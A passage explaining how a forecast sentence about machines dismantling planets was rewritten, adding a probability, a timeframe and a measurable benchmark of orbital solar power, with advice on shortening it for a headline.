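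The new sentence gives a probability because "science fiction" names a genre and doesn't show how likely an idea is. It also replaces test scores with a physical event that an engineer could measure. Generating 20 terawatts, about as much as the world uses now, would take roughly 60,000 square kilometres of solar panels in orbit, an area a little smaller than Latvia. The original had no date, so readers could take it as a claim about next year or about all of time, and could accept the first but reject the second. The new sentence uses the same condition as the other rewritten sentence, so readers can compare the two. Both forecasters think industry in space is more likely than the removal of part of a planet, because builders could use asteroids instead.

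Neither sentence would fit in a headline. An editor with room for ten words should probably keep the "if" and leave out the year, since so many newspapers got the year wrong in January. "If machines ran all industry, would they dismantle planets?" gives no probability, but it doesn't state that this will happen.
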